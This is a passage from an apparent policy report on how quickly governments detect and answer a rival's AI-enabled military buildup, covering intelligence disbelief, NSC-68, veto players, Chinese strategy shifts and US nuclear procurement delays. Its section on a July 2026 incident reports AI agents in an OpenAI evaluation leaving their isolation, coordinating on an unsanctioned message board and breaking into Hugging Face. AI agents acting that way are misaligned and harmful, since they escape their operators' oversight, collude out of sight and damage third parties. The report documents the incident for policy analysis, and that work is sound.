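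Betts doubted that reorganizing intelligence agencies would solve this. Remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case take time that leaders do not have or replace old errors with new ones. While briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. A government that assumed the worst about every advance in a rival's AI would spend heavily on dangers that never arrived, as Podvig thinks the United States did over Soviet missiles in the 1970s. After two or three such false alarms, its leaders would have good reason to doubt the next warning.

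These cases are limited as evidence about a buildup. Betts chose attacks that surprised their victims, and warnings that leaders heeded are harder to find because nothing happened afterward. The cases therefore show that disbelief can defeat good intelligence, but not how often it does. The attacks were also imminent, whereas a buildup lasting several years gives doubters repeated chances to change their minds. Leaders may also be only partly convinced, and *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani 2025) argues that warnings can fall anywhere between full success and complete failure. For example, a government might accept that a rival is building a network to track submarines but still think it has ten years when it has three.

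Better satellites and spies can reveal a buildup sooner, but they do not make leaders believe the evidence, and disbelief lengthens the response time. In the earlier illustration, the first sign came in year 1, the attacker's capability worked in year 4, and a four-year crash program left a one-year window of vulnerability. If leaders spent an extra year doubting the evidence, the window would double to two years. If the response took only seven months, leaders could doubt the warning for more than two years and still act in time.

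### NSC-68 and the Korean War

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Western aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive debris from the explosion, which gave Washington physical evidence within weeks. Some senior officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, they needed further intelligence before they accepted it.

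President Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, and on January 31, 1950 he ordered a review of American strategy. State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze completed the resulting top-secret report, NSC-68, in April. NSC-68 estimated that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and treated that as the critical date for American security. It called for a rapid buildup of American and allied strength but gave no cost estimate. Nitze privately expected it to cost around $40 billion a year, about three times the existing defense budget.

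For more than two months the report led to no new funding. Truman sent it back to the National Security Council for details, including costs, and kept to a defense budget of about $13 billion for the fiscal year starting in July. On June 25, North Korea invaded the South.

| Defense appropriations for fiscal year 1951 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Regular budget | $13 billion |
| Supplement, September 1950 | $12 billion |
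| Supplement, January 1951 | $17 billion |
| Supplement, May 1951 | $6 billion |
| Total | $48 billion |

The final figure was more than three and a half times the regular budget. Some of the money paid for the war in Korea, but much of it went to the wider buildup that NSC-68 had called for. The United States also sent four more divisions to Europe. Truman formally adopted NSC-68's conclusions at the end of September 1950.

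About thirteen months passed between the Soviet test and the first large supplement. Truman's government took five months to order a review and two and a half to write it. More than two months then passed before the invasion created a political opening, and Congress provided the money three months later. Congress acted that quickly partly because the administration already had an argument for rearmament and a rough idea of its scale. If the review had started in June, Truman would have been asking Congress for money while his officials were still deciding what the country needed.

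NSC-68 got its funding because of a shock quite different from the threat it described. Nitze and his colleagues worried mainly about Soviet atomic bombs and Soviet power in general, while the invasion of South Korea was a conventional attack on a country that the United States had no treaty obligation to defend. Supporters of rearmament treated the invasion as evidence for their view of Soviet intentions, and most of Washington agreed. A government worried about a rival's AI could likewise get funding for its countermeasures because of an unrelated crisis. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 also released money for existing plans.

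A sudden shock is an unreliable way to prompt a response. Nobody in April 1950 knew that war would start in Korea in June, and without it Truman would probably have approved a much smaller increase in defense spending. The United States also had a long time to respond. NSC-68 estimated that the critical date was four years away, in mid-1954, so losing thirteen months still left nearly four-fifths of the time between the Soviet test and that date. If a rival's buildup took two years, the same delay would use up more than half the time available.

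### Would a rival notice an AI takeoff?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, contains the most direct argument that a rival would notice in time. Delaney examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. The threat of sabotage deters only if the country making it can see the rival's progress. For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the country watching it.

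The argument is that China has strong reasons to follow American AI closely and capable spies to do it with, while American laboratories probably cannot keep their technical progress secret. An extremely fast takeoff might catch China unprepared, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. A takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden jump in capabilities, perhaps after a large algorithmic breakthrough, could deny China that time, but Delaney thinks such a jump would be surprising because progress so far has been fairly steady.

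METR's fairly smooth time-horizon trend supports that up to a point. But the trend has steepened, and it covers only models that METR has been able to test. A breakthrough inside a laboratory could go unseen for months. A dramatic public demonstration of a jump in capability might act as a focusing event and prompt decisions sooner than a smooth trend would, making up for some of the lost time. A secret jump would shorten the time available without giving the rival's leaders anything to react to.

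Disbelief may be a bigger problem than secrecy. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence could therefore describe an American model accurately to leaders who saw no danger in it. Even leaders who believed the report would have to predict what an unprecedented technology could do, which is much harder than finding out what it does now. They would also have no obvious moment to act, since a laboratory can add computing power and train larger models in small steps, none of which seems to justify a crisis.

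The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 was a single event, and American aircraft collected its fallout. Some senior Americans still doubted that the Soviets had a bomb. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that the first superintelligence will produce no comparable signal, and that governments will accept its existence slowly and in stages. Officials could doubt an ambiguous set of test scores for much longer than they doubted the evidence of a Soviet bomb.

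Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, Delaney sees about a 60 percent chance that it would take action severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months. That estimate is not higher partly because such a decision would be psychologically and institutionally difficult. Together, the estimates imply about a 42 percent chance that China would both expect the threat and take such action. These are one person's estimates and nobody can test them, but they imply about a 40 percent chance that China would do too little even if it saw the danger.

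A state could notice a takeoff and still not survive it. The responses in Delaney's paper begin with cyberattacks on data centers, which a country with trained hackers could launch fairly quickly. Building new missile launchers or quieter submarines takes years. An eighteen-month takeoff might therefore leave China enough time for sabotage but far too little to rebuild its nuclear forces.

### The response to the July 2026 break-in

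In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The break-in had most of the features Birkland looked for, since it was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow.

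Over the next five months, American authorities took several steps on AI safety and oversight.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Link to the break-in | Voluntary for companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer to mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible: it covers safety incidents | No |
| September 29 | President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Not established | Yes |
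| Late October | The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | Possible: part of the same investigation | No |
| November 16 | California sued OpenAI | Direct | No |
| December 3 | The White House announced that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 | Not established | Yes |

Only California's lawsuit is clearly connected to the attack, which the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). The suit took about four months to file. The FTC investigation is harder to classify because it is so broad, and the break-in may have influenced it without being the reason for it. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), described a consumer protection inquiry that began in the summer and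 reportedly sought documents on safeguards and privacy policies as well as incidents. Later that month, people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (October 2026).

The White House's September accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The December announcement gave the accord its first deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could prove important, but they would arrive six months after the break-in.

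None of the steps in the table was a new law. Officials used existing powers, such as the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices, or asked companies to make commitments. Kingdon's account would predict roughly this response when a shock occurs and no widely supported bill is ready, though legislation often takes longer than five months even after a serious accident.

The Hugging Face attack is an imperfect guide to how Washington would react to a foreign buildup. The agents belonged to an American company, the damage was limited, and no rival gained from it. A Chinese system that found American submarines would alarm the Pentagon far more, and the military has money and authority that the FTC lacks. But the Pentagon could respond only if it knew about the system, and China would have strong reasons to hide it. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had a victim and an outside investigation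 within weeks.

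## Whether democracies or autocracies decide faster

Once a government accepts that a rival's buildup is dangerous, it has to choose a response and get the agreement of everyone who could block it. Many people expect autocracies to do this faster, but the theory behind that expectation only partly supports it. An autocrat can move money from roads to missiles without winning a vote, while a US president who wants new submarines has to persuade a Congress that the other party may control. Since 1949, China has had both a change of strategy that one man pushed through almost alone and an eleven-year delay in responding to a clear threat.

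### Counting vetoes

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Some, like the US House, Senate and president, get their power from a constitution. Others are parties whose votes a coalition government needs.

Suppose a country spends 3 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defense, and each veto player accepts any change that brings spending closer to the level it prefers. A president who prefers 6 percent would accept anything between 3 and 9. A Senate that prefers 5 percent would accept up to 7, and a House that prefers 3.5 percent would accept up to 4. All three can therefore agree only on a figure between 3 and 4 percent. If the House preferred 2.5 percent, it would block any increase, however alarmed the president was.

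Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player prefers to current policy the "winset" of the status quo. It shrinks as veto players move further apart. Adding veto players may shrink it too, but the Senate in this example makes no difference because its preference lies between those of the other two. Three veto players who agree are no more of an obstacle than one. A shock can bring divided veto players together, as the invasion of South Korea did in 1950.

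Democracies do not always have more veto players than autocracies. Tsebelis counts many in the United States and Italy but only one in Britain and Greece, where a single party usually governed alone. In his theory, many veto players with distant views will prevent large policy changes, but a single veto player may or may not make them. An autocrat who doubts the threat, for example, can leave policy alone for years. The theory concerns how far policy can move, and it bears on speed only indirectly, through the time that bargaining takes.

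Some of the best evidence comes from a rule change in what is now the European Union. Until 1987, its governments in practice needed unanimity to pass joint laws. They then agreed to let a large majority decide. Hundreds of laws followed, and the countries completed their single market within five years, according to *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000). Tsebelis also compared laws on working hours and conditions across parliamentary democracies. Countries with few veto players passed significant laws more often, while those with many passed more laws overall, most of them minor.

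None of this evidence concerns defense, and the labor-law comparison includes no autocracies. *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, disputes the broader claim that having more veto players makes it harder for a country to adapt.

### Alert levels and appropriations

The number of veto players also depends on what a government wants to do. A US president can raise the alert level of the country's nuclear forces alone, as an autocrat could, but cannot appropriate money. A spending bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The United States could therefore respond to a threat by sending more submarines to sea long before it approved the money for new ones.

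Delay can come from the executive rather than Congress. For most of the thirteen months between the first Soviet nuclear test and the first large increase in American defense spending, Truman had not asked Congress for the money. He may have held back partly because he expected Congress to refuse, so its power to refuse may have contributed to the delay before he made any request. But an autocrat with the same doubts about the threat could have waited just as long.

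### Bad news

An autocrat's freedom to act quickly helps only if someone reports the problem. Peng Dehuai led the drafting of China's first national military strategy, which the armed forces adopted in 1956. He lost his post in 1959 after criticizing the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign (Fravel 2018, *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*). Officials who have seen a colleague punished for criticism will hesitate to report that the leader's expensive new missile silos no longer offer protection.

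Secrecy adds to the difficulty because the officers who know how missile trucks move may have no contact with the analysts who know what foreign satellites can see. In an autocracy, a leader's mistake can go uncorrected until the leader loses power. Democracies also compartmentalize nuclear secrets, but legislators, auditors and journalists have some chance of finding a mistake and forcing leaders to reconsider it.

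These are reasons to doubt that autocracies respond faster, though they do not show that democracies respond well. Israel was a democracy in 1973, when its leaders dismissed a correct warning of attack. The American fear of a "window of vulnerability" grew during an open debate in the 1970s, and Podvig concluded that the fear was mistaken.

### China's changes of strategy

China has adopted nine national military strategies since 1949. Fravel counts three as major changes because they required the armed forces to prepare for a new kind of war. In each case, a recent war had shown that fighting had changed, and Communist Party leaders were united.

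Party unity matters because leaders who agree on who is in charge and on basic policy leave military planning to senior officers, who are party members themselves. When the leaders disagree, the officers get drawn into the struggle or spend their time on political campaigns. Fravel doubts that a foreign threat can end such a split, since the dispute is usually about power or the party's fundamental policies.

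The longest delay began in 1969, when the Soviet Union became a clear military threat. It deployed almost fifty divisions along China's northern border. China kept its strategy of "luring the enemy in deep", which meant giving up territory, possibly including Beijing, and wearing the invader down in a long war. From 1973 General Su Yu argued in reports to the leadership that this would not work against fast, modern armies. He warned that traditional Chinese methods of attacking tanks, such as throwing grenades through the viewing slits, could not destroy Soviet armor.

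For more than ten years the party was too divided to act on this, first by the Cultural Revolution and then by the contest to succeed Mao, who died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping had largely won that contest by early 1980. In May the new chief of staff proposed a meeting of senior officers to discuss how to fight the opening phase of a war, and Deng approved a new strategy about five months later.

Political divisions also slowed China's response to the Gulf War. Chinese commanders began studying the war within days of its end in 1991, but the leadership was still split over the Tiananmen Square crackdown and economic reform. Deng's side prevailed at a party congress in October 1992, and China adopted a new military strategy in January 1993.

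Carrying out these decisions took much longer than making them. One way to measure the delay is by when the armed forces issued new operations regulations, their basic rules for fighting.

| Strategy adopted | Event that showed the need | From event to decision | From decision to new regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | End of the Korean War, 1953 | About 3 years | 5 years |
| 1980 | Soviet threat, from 1969 | 11 years | About 8 years |
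| 1993 | End of the Gulf War, 1991 | About 2 years | 6 years |

After a smaller revision in 2004, the armed forces started drafting regulations but never issued them.

A fast decision can also be a bad one. In 1964, at a meeting of party officials rather than generals, Mao replaced the existing plan to defend the coast with a strategy of "luring the enemy in deep." Fravel finds no urgent foreign threat that would explain the change, and argues that Mao wanted grounds for attacking the party's economic planners. Because no one else's veto mattered, Mao could change the strategy almost at once. China was still committed to the new strategy when the Soviet divisions arrived five years later.

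Three major changes are a small sample, and Fravel acknowledges that party unity is hard to measure. A leadership could easily be judged united just because it agreed on a strategy. The study also leaves out nuclear strategy, which party leaders never delegated to the military. They consistently aimed for a force that could retaliate after an attack, though they kept it small for decades. A nuclear response might therefore avoid the delays that held up conventional strategy, but it would depend heavily on the attention of a few top leaders.

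### The Rocket Force purges

The Rocket Force operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, so it would have to field many of the likely countermeasures, such as decoys and new mobile launchers. In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced its commander and its political commissar with officers from other services. By early 2026, ThePrint reported, investigations had cut the Central Military Commission, the supreme command of the armed forces, from seven members to two, leaving only Xi and one vice chairman.

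According to a study described by ThePrint, a near-term effect was "almost certain" if connections had decided promotions, corrupt contracts had produced faulty weapons and morale had suffered. The study described the effects as "temporary" and predicted that modernization would continue. American officials have reached a similar view. The Pentagon's December 2025 report found that China was still progressing toward its military goals for 2027, according to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026). An American general told a House subcommittee in April that the buildup was continuing despite the purge, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

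China's nuclear arsenal kept growing, from the low 200s of warheads around 2020 to the low 600s through 2024, and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to Pentagon figures cited by Erickson (2025). But much of that period came before the purges, and the programs behind the growth were already under way. Warhead counts are also weak evidence of whether the missiles work, or whether China's leaders could quickly settle on a different response to a new threat.

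The purges probably matter most at that earlier point, when someone has to tell Xi that an American system can follow China's missile trucks and someone has to propose an alternative. Xi could presumably already overrule the other members of the commission, so removing five of them left him with fewer advisers but eliminated few vetoes. On Tsebelis's theory, the removals should therefore do little to speed up decisions.

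It is hard to judge whether the current purges will slow decisions by China's leaders, because a purge does not always mean that the party is divided. In 1954 the leaders agreed to remove two senior colleagues, and the party adopted a major new strategy two years later. After Tiananmen, the party investigated officers' loyalty while it was divided, and strategy stalled. Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these cases the current purges resemble.

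### States that fail to respond

Agreement among leaders matters outside China too. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) uses the term "underbalancing" for when states miss a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". A state that balanced properly would build up its forces or find allies. Schweller concludes that fragmented states, whose leaders are constrained by domestic politics, are the most likely to underbalance.

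In a later book of the same name, Schweller explains such failures with four conditions inside the threatened state: leaders disagree about the danger or the remedy, lasting factions divide them, society is split, or the government is too insecure to demand sacrifices. Any of these can occur in a democracy or an autocracy. His cases include France before the First World War, Britain and France between the world wars, and the war of the 1860s between Paraguay, then a dictatorship, and its three neighbors.

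The number of vetoes alone does not explain why interwar Britain was slow to rearm against Germany. From 1931 its governments had very large parliamentary majorities. Its leaders had the power to spend more but disagreed about how much danger Germany posed and what the country could afford.

The theory works better for explaining past failures than for predicting new ones. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book notes that threatening states are generally easy to identify in hindsight. At the time, leaders may disagree because the evidence is ambiguous, as it probably would be for a secret AI-driven buildup. A united leadership would respond sooner, but it could also respond quickly to a danger that did not exist.

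### What spending records show

Brauner (2014) used data on up to 112 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that democracies spent a smaller share of GDP on the military than autocracies did. The gap seems to depend on external threats. *Democracy, external threat, and military spending (2021)* found it only among countries that saw no significant external threat.

Those results concern levels of spending, and a country that always spends 5 percent of GDP may never respond to anything. A study by von Hagen Jamar (2017) of the "long 19th century", roughly from the French Revolution to the First World War, addresses the question more directly. It found that democracies' military investment rose and fell with foreign threats, while autocracies' investment responded less. Elected leaders have an incentive to provide security to the whole public, while autocrats may spend on the army for other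 reasons, such as keeping its officers loyal. The finding runs against the common view that autocracies react faster, although armies of that period could expand much more quickly than a modern nuclear force can.

*What drives interstate balancing*, a working paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, examined the weaker side in 18 violent territorial disputes, mainly between 1960 and 2007. More democratic governments kept fewer soldiers relative to population, but regime type had no apparent effect on military spending as a share of GDP. The government's share of the economy, the study's measure of state strength, predicted both measures. The study related conditions in one year to troop levels and spending in the next, so a government that decided in three months could look the same as one that took eleven.

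No published study appears to compare how long democracies and autocracies take to get from the first warning to a decision to rearm or a working weapon. The spending studies give little reason to expect autocracies to be much faster, but they cannot rule out a difference of several months.

A difference of that size could matter. In the earlier illustration, a four-year crash program left a one-year window of vulnerability. If a democracy spent twelve months of those four years deciding, and an autocracy needed only one month, the autocracy's window would shrink to a month. If procurement took fifteen years instead, saving the same eleven months would still leave a window of about eleven years. The autocracy would lose its advantage even in the crash program if its officials took an extra year to admit that the old missiles were vulnerable.

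## How long nuclear budgets, procurement and doctrine take

After a government chooses a response, it still has to pay for it, build it and write it into its war plans. The United States publishes more about these steps than any other nuclear power, so most of the evidence is American. The most expensive US weapon programs are now expected to take more than twelve years to put a first usable version into service, while Pimpale estimates that an AI-driven breakout would take two to five years.

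### From a requirement to the first units

Suppose the US Navy learns in January 2027 that a rival may be able to track its missile submarines, and wants a new kind of decoy. The Navy has to write a requirement, a formal statement of what the decoy must do, and persuade the rest of the Pentagon to accept it. This process has often taken more than a year, although the Pentagon began overhauling it in 2025. The Navy also needs money. In January 2027 the fiscal year 2028 budget is almost ready for Congress, so funding for the decoy would normally have to wait for fiscal year 2029.

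| Date | Step in the fiscal 2029 budget |
|---|---|
| Summer 2027 | The Navy sends its spending plan to the secretary of defense |
| Autumn 2027 | Pentagon and White House officials review and change the plan |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress |
| October 2028 | The fiscal year begins |
| Early 2029, if Congress is late | The spending bill becomes law |

The Navy would wait 21 months if Congress passed the defense spending bill on time and more than two years if it did not. The bill for fiscal year 2024 became law almost six months into the year. Until a bill passes, the government usually runs on temporary funding, which generally cannot pay for new programs. The Pentagon can sometimes shorten the wait by moving money between programs or asking for an emergency spending bill, as Truman did in 1950.

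This calendar also affects what the military buys. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticizes the need for programs to secure long-term funding before the military knows what it needs. Officials then have a reason to spend the money quickly, before another program takes it. A decoy designed this way might work against the sensors a rival had in 2027 but be useless against the ones it had by the time the decoy entered service.

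A funded program usually spends years on early design before the Pentagon approves it for development, a decision called Milestone B. Testing takes years more. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, entered development in about 2021 and made its first test flights in late 2024. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), it had flown nine tests and had 27 more to complete before September 2027, when the Air Force plans to start testing it in realistic conditions. The program aims to reach initial operational capability by November 2030, meaning that some units will have the weapon and be able to operate and maintain it.

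Even this fairly healthy program has had delays. Its initial capability slipped by four months, largely because the old aircraft that support the tests were often unfit to fly. Air Force leaders also stretched production by a year because near-term budgets were tight, which helped raise the program's total cost by $347 million.

### What the twelve-year average measures

GAO's July 2026 assessment covered 104 programs that will cost more than $2.4 trillion. Seventy-five were major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for the costliest weapons. Another 23 were on a fast track, and six had not formally started. The 75 major programs average just over twelve years from formal start to initial operational capability.

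| Major programs | Number | Average time from start to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already have initial capability | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Expect it on a stated date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years) |
| Have no stated date, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

The headline figure matches the 17 programs still under way, so it appears to be a forecast. The average across all 60 programs with known dates is about 11.4 years. The difference is small, but the completed programs are better evidence because their dates can no longer slip.

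GAO expects the average to grow, partly because it excludes six programs that are setting new dates, most of them after long delays. If those six each took 15 years, the forecast for unfinished programs would rise from 12.4 years to about 13. In the past year, two programs officially delayed initial capability by more than twelve months. Eight more postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests or production decisions, but kept their final dates. They plan to do the same work in less time, and GAO doubts they will manage it.

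The average understates a country's reaction cycle at both ends. It excludes the time needed to notice a threat and persuade the Pentagon to begin a program, and it counts only until the first units are ready, although a navy that needs twelve submarines is not much safer with one. It may also exclude failed programs, since a weapon that never enters service has no delivery time. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion.

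The average is probably too long an estimate for cheap countermeasures. A program normally counts as major only if it will cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy, and road netting and simple decoy launchers might cost far less. The average also includes helicopters, satellites and aircraft carriers, most of which have nothing to do with protecting nuclear forces, and the programs that do protect them are among the largest and slowest.

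### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the land-based missile the United States has relied on since the 1970s. The Air Force also has to replace more than 600 Minuteman silos, command bunkers and other facilities across five states.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | The program starts |
| September 2020 | The Pentagon approves development, with a first flight due in 2023 and initial capability in 2029 |
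| January 2024 | The Air Force tells Congress that costs have passed a legal limit |
| July 2024 | The Pentagon lets the program continue but withdraws development approval |
| Spring 2025 | The Air Force decides to build new silos and abandon the old ones |
| February 2026 | The Air Force sets a new target for initial capability, the early 2030s |
| October 2026 | The Air Force starts a second environmental review |
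| December 2026 | The Pentagon is close to approving development again |

The 2024 review put the cost of the Sentinel ICBM at $140.9 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. The Air Force had still not finished its new cost figures in autumn 2026, when Aviation Week published *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the new approval was near.

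If "early 2030s" means 2031 to 2033, Sentinel will take 15 to 17 years from program start to initial capability, compared with the 13 originally planned. Replacing the whole force will take much longer. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) warns that the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman III through 2050, which is 14 years longer than planned and 34 years after Sentinel began.

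Some of the causes are technical. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman's infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In January 2026 engineers were still designing the new silo and launch control center, and only four of the 15 technologies on the program's critical list were mature. Programmers had written about 18 percent of the software. The amount of code had barely changed since late 2024, because the team had gone back to working out what the software needed to do. Officials say the missile itself did not cause the program's troubles (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). GAO is less confident in it, because several components had problems in ground tests and may need design changes.

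Other causes are administrative. By December 2026 the program had gone nearly two and a half years without development approval. For about eight months of that, Northrop Grumman, the contractor, was under orders to stop designing and building launch facilities. The second environmental review is necessary because the first, finished in 2023, assumed a different plan. Up to 120 of the 450 new silos may stand on land the Air Force does not yet own. The Air Force has also admitted that its usual decision-making was slow. Its *Delivering deterrence* describes problems that used to require "sequential coordination across multiple organizations". In August 2025 the defense secretary put Sentinel and several other programs under one general, who can settle such problems directly.

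No published account divides the delay between these causes, and doing so would be hard because they overlap. The contractor tested rocket motors during the two and a half years when the program had no approval, so that time was not all lost. The administrative steps also followed from technical mistakes. The Pentagon withdrew approval because costs had soared, and they had soared largely because the old silos and cables were in worse shape than planners had assumed. In an emergency, Congress could waive the environmental review and the president could give approval in an afternoon, but the Air Force would still have to finish the software, dig 450 silos and lay thousands of miles of cable.

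Some of the recent improvement in Sentinel's schedule comes from a change in what counts as the first flight. In 2025 the program planned that flight for March 2028. It now expects to fly in 2027, and Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reported in September that the Air Force had assembled an inert missile upright in preparation. But the March 2028 flight was to launch from a silo, and the first five flights will now launch from a pad above ground. The program has delayed the first silo launch by about two years, to spring 2030. Flying earlier from a pad is sensible engineering because problems with the missile will show up sooner, but it does not mean the whole system will be ready sooner.

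### Missile submarines in the United States and Britain

The program to replace the Navy's Ohio-class missile submarines with the Columbia class formally began in January 2011. The Navy plans to reach initial capability in October 2030, almost twenty years later. It has long called Columbia its top priority, yet the first boat fell at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

In early 2026, delivery of the submarine USS *District of Columbia* was in danger of slipping beyond 2030. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the Navy's submarine programs, divided the hours of work remaining by the hours completed each week and estimated that the work would take about four more years. The shipyard then began operating around the clock, raised wages and worked more closely with suppliers. Its weekly output had doubled by July and was nearly two and a half times the early-2026 rate by November,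 according to Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*. At the November rate, four years' work would take about 19 months, so delivery in 2028 is plausible again.

The recovery shows that a yard can build a submarine much faster under pressure, but the Navy already had a finished design, a trained workforce and a mostly built submarine. GAO had also warned that rushing could backfire, because workers have little room once a hull is full of equipment, and the yard may not have enough people to test everything on the new schedule. The same industry must also build the five Columbia-class submarines and nine Virginia-class attack submarines for which the Navy awarded $76.6 billion in July 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). In mid-2025, shipbuilders were completing about one Virginia-class boat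 a year, half the Navy's goal, because they lacked experienced workers and suppliers delivered late.

Britain's new Dreadnought-class missile submarines have followed a similar schedule. Parliament voted in March 2007 to replace the Vanguard class, and the government expected the first new boat to begin patrols in about 2024. In 2010 a new government moved the date to 2028, partly to save money, and in 2015 a defense review moved it to the early 2030s, around 25 years after the vote. Parliament approved construction in July 2016, nine years after the first vote.

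The 2010 delay was largely a choice by ministers, who judged that the old submarines could last longer and saw no new threat that changed their minds. The American and British programs also share a missile compartment design, so one fault can delay both. In 2018, inspectors found bad welds in missile tubes meant for both classes of submarine.

### Plans in China and Russia

China's armed forces plan in five-year periods that match the national economic plans, and the current plan runs from 2026 to 2030. If new programs could begin only with a new plan, the response to a threat noticed at a random moment would be delayed by two and a half years on average. The real delay is probably shorter, because China also sets a defense budget every year and can adjust a plan halfway through.

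Construction is easier for outsiders to measure. In 2021 satellite images revealed three large fields of missile silos in northern China, where the earliest digging had begun the year before. The Pentagon estimated that China had finished at least 300 silos by the end of 2022, and in late 2025 it estimated that more than 100 of them held missiles. The United States started work on a single prototype Sentinel silo in February 2026. Silos evidently do not have to take decades to build. But China was digging in empty desert for missiles it had already developed, and nobody outside its government knows when its leaders ordered the silos, so the planning may have taken anywhere from one year to ten.

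Russia buys weapons under ten-year state armament programs, which it is supposed to renew about every five years. The successor to the 2011 to 2020 program should have started in 2016, but the government postponed it during an economic downturn and began it in 2018. Russia also revises its programs privately, so outsiders cannot tell a new decision from an old one that has finally received money.

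Official announcements are a poor guide to when Russian weapons work. The heavy Sarmat missile was due to enter service between 2018 and 2020, but didn't make its first full test flight until April 2022. A senior official declared it operational in September 2023. A year later, satellite images showed a large crater at its test silo, where a missile had apparently exploded. In late 2025, President Putin was still promising to deploy it. Sarmat's delivery time could differ by several years depending on which event counts as success.

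Comparisons between countries are weak because China and Russia publish neither program start dates nor anything like GAO's audits, and the American average leaves out classified programs. There is ample evidence that American procurement is slow, but the records cannot show that rival countries are much faster.

### How often nuclear doctrine changes

A government can also respond by changing how it would use the weapons it has. In the United States, this usually involves three documents. A nuclear posture review sets general policy, the president's employment guidance then defines what military plans must achieve, and the war plans assign weapons to targets. The United States completed five posture reviews between 1994 and 2022.

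| Posture review | Years since the previous one | Next employment guidance | Time from review to guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1994 | – | November 1997 | About 3 years |
| January 2002 | 7 | June 2002 | About 5 months |
| April 2010 | 8 | June 2013 | About 3 years |
| February 2018 | 8 | 2019 | About 1 year |
| October 2022 | 5 | March 2024 | About 1.5 years |

U.S. nuclear posture reviews have come about seven years apart on average, so a buildup lasting two to five years could start and finish between two of them. But the intervals mostly reflect changes of president, and a president can order a review at any time. The time it takes to turn presidential guidance into war plans is mostly secret. The plan that followed President Clinton's guidance of November 1997 reportedly took effect about eleven months later, in October 1998.

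In 2026 the Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" over the posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). It announced the review in March, senior officials previewed the results in August, and the work was still under way in September. Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, reportedly wants more options for limited nuclear use and less emphasis on damage limitation, the old requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces. If the president accepts this, the United States could change a decades-old policy in about a year.

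Whether to enlarge the deployed strategic force is a harder question and has waited longer. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that the Biden administration put off the decision as China's arsenal grew. Colby and the head of Strategic Command did not directly address the question in August, five years after the Chinese silo fields became public. Congress had meanwhile paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines, so some preparation went ahead without a decision.

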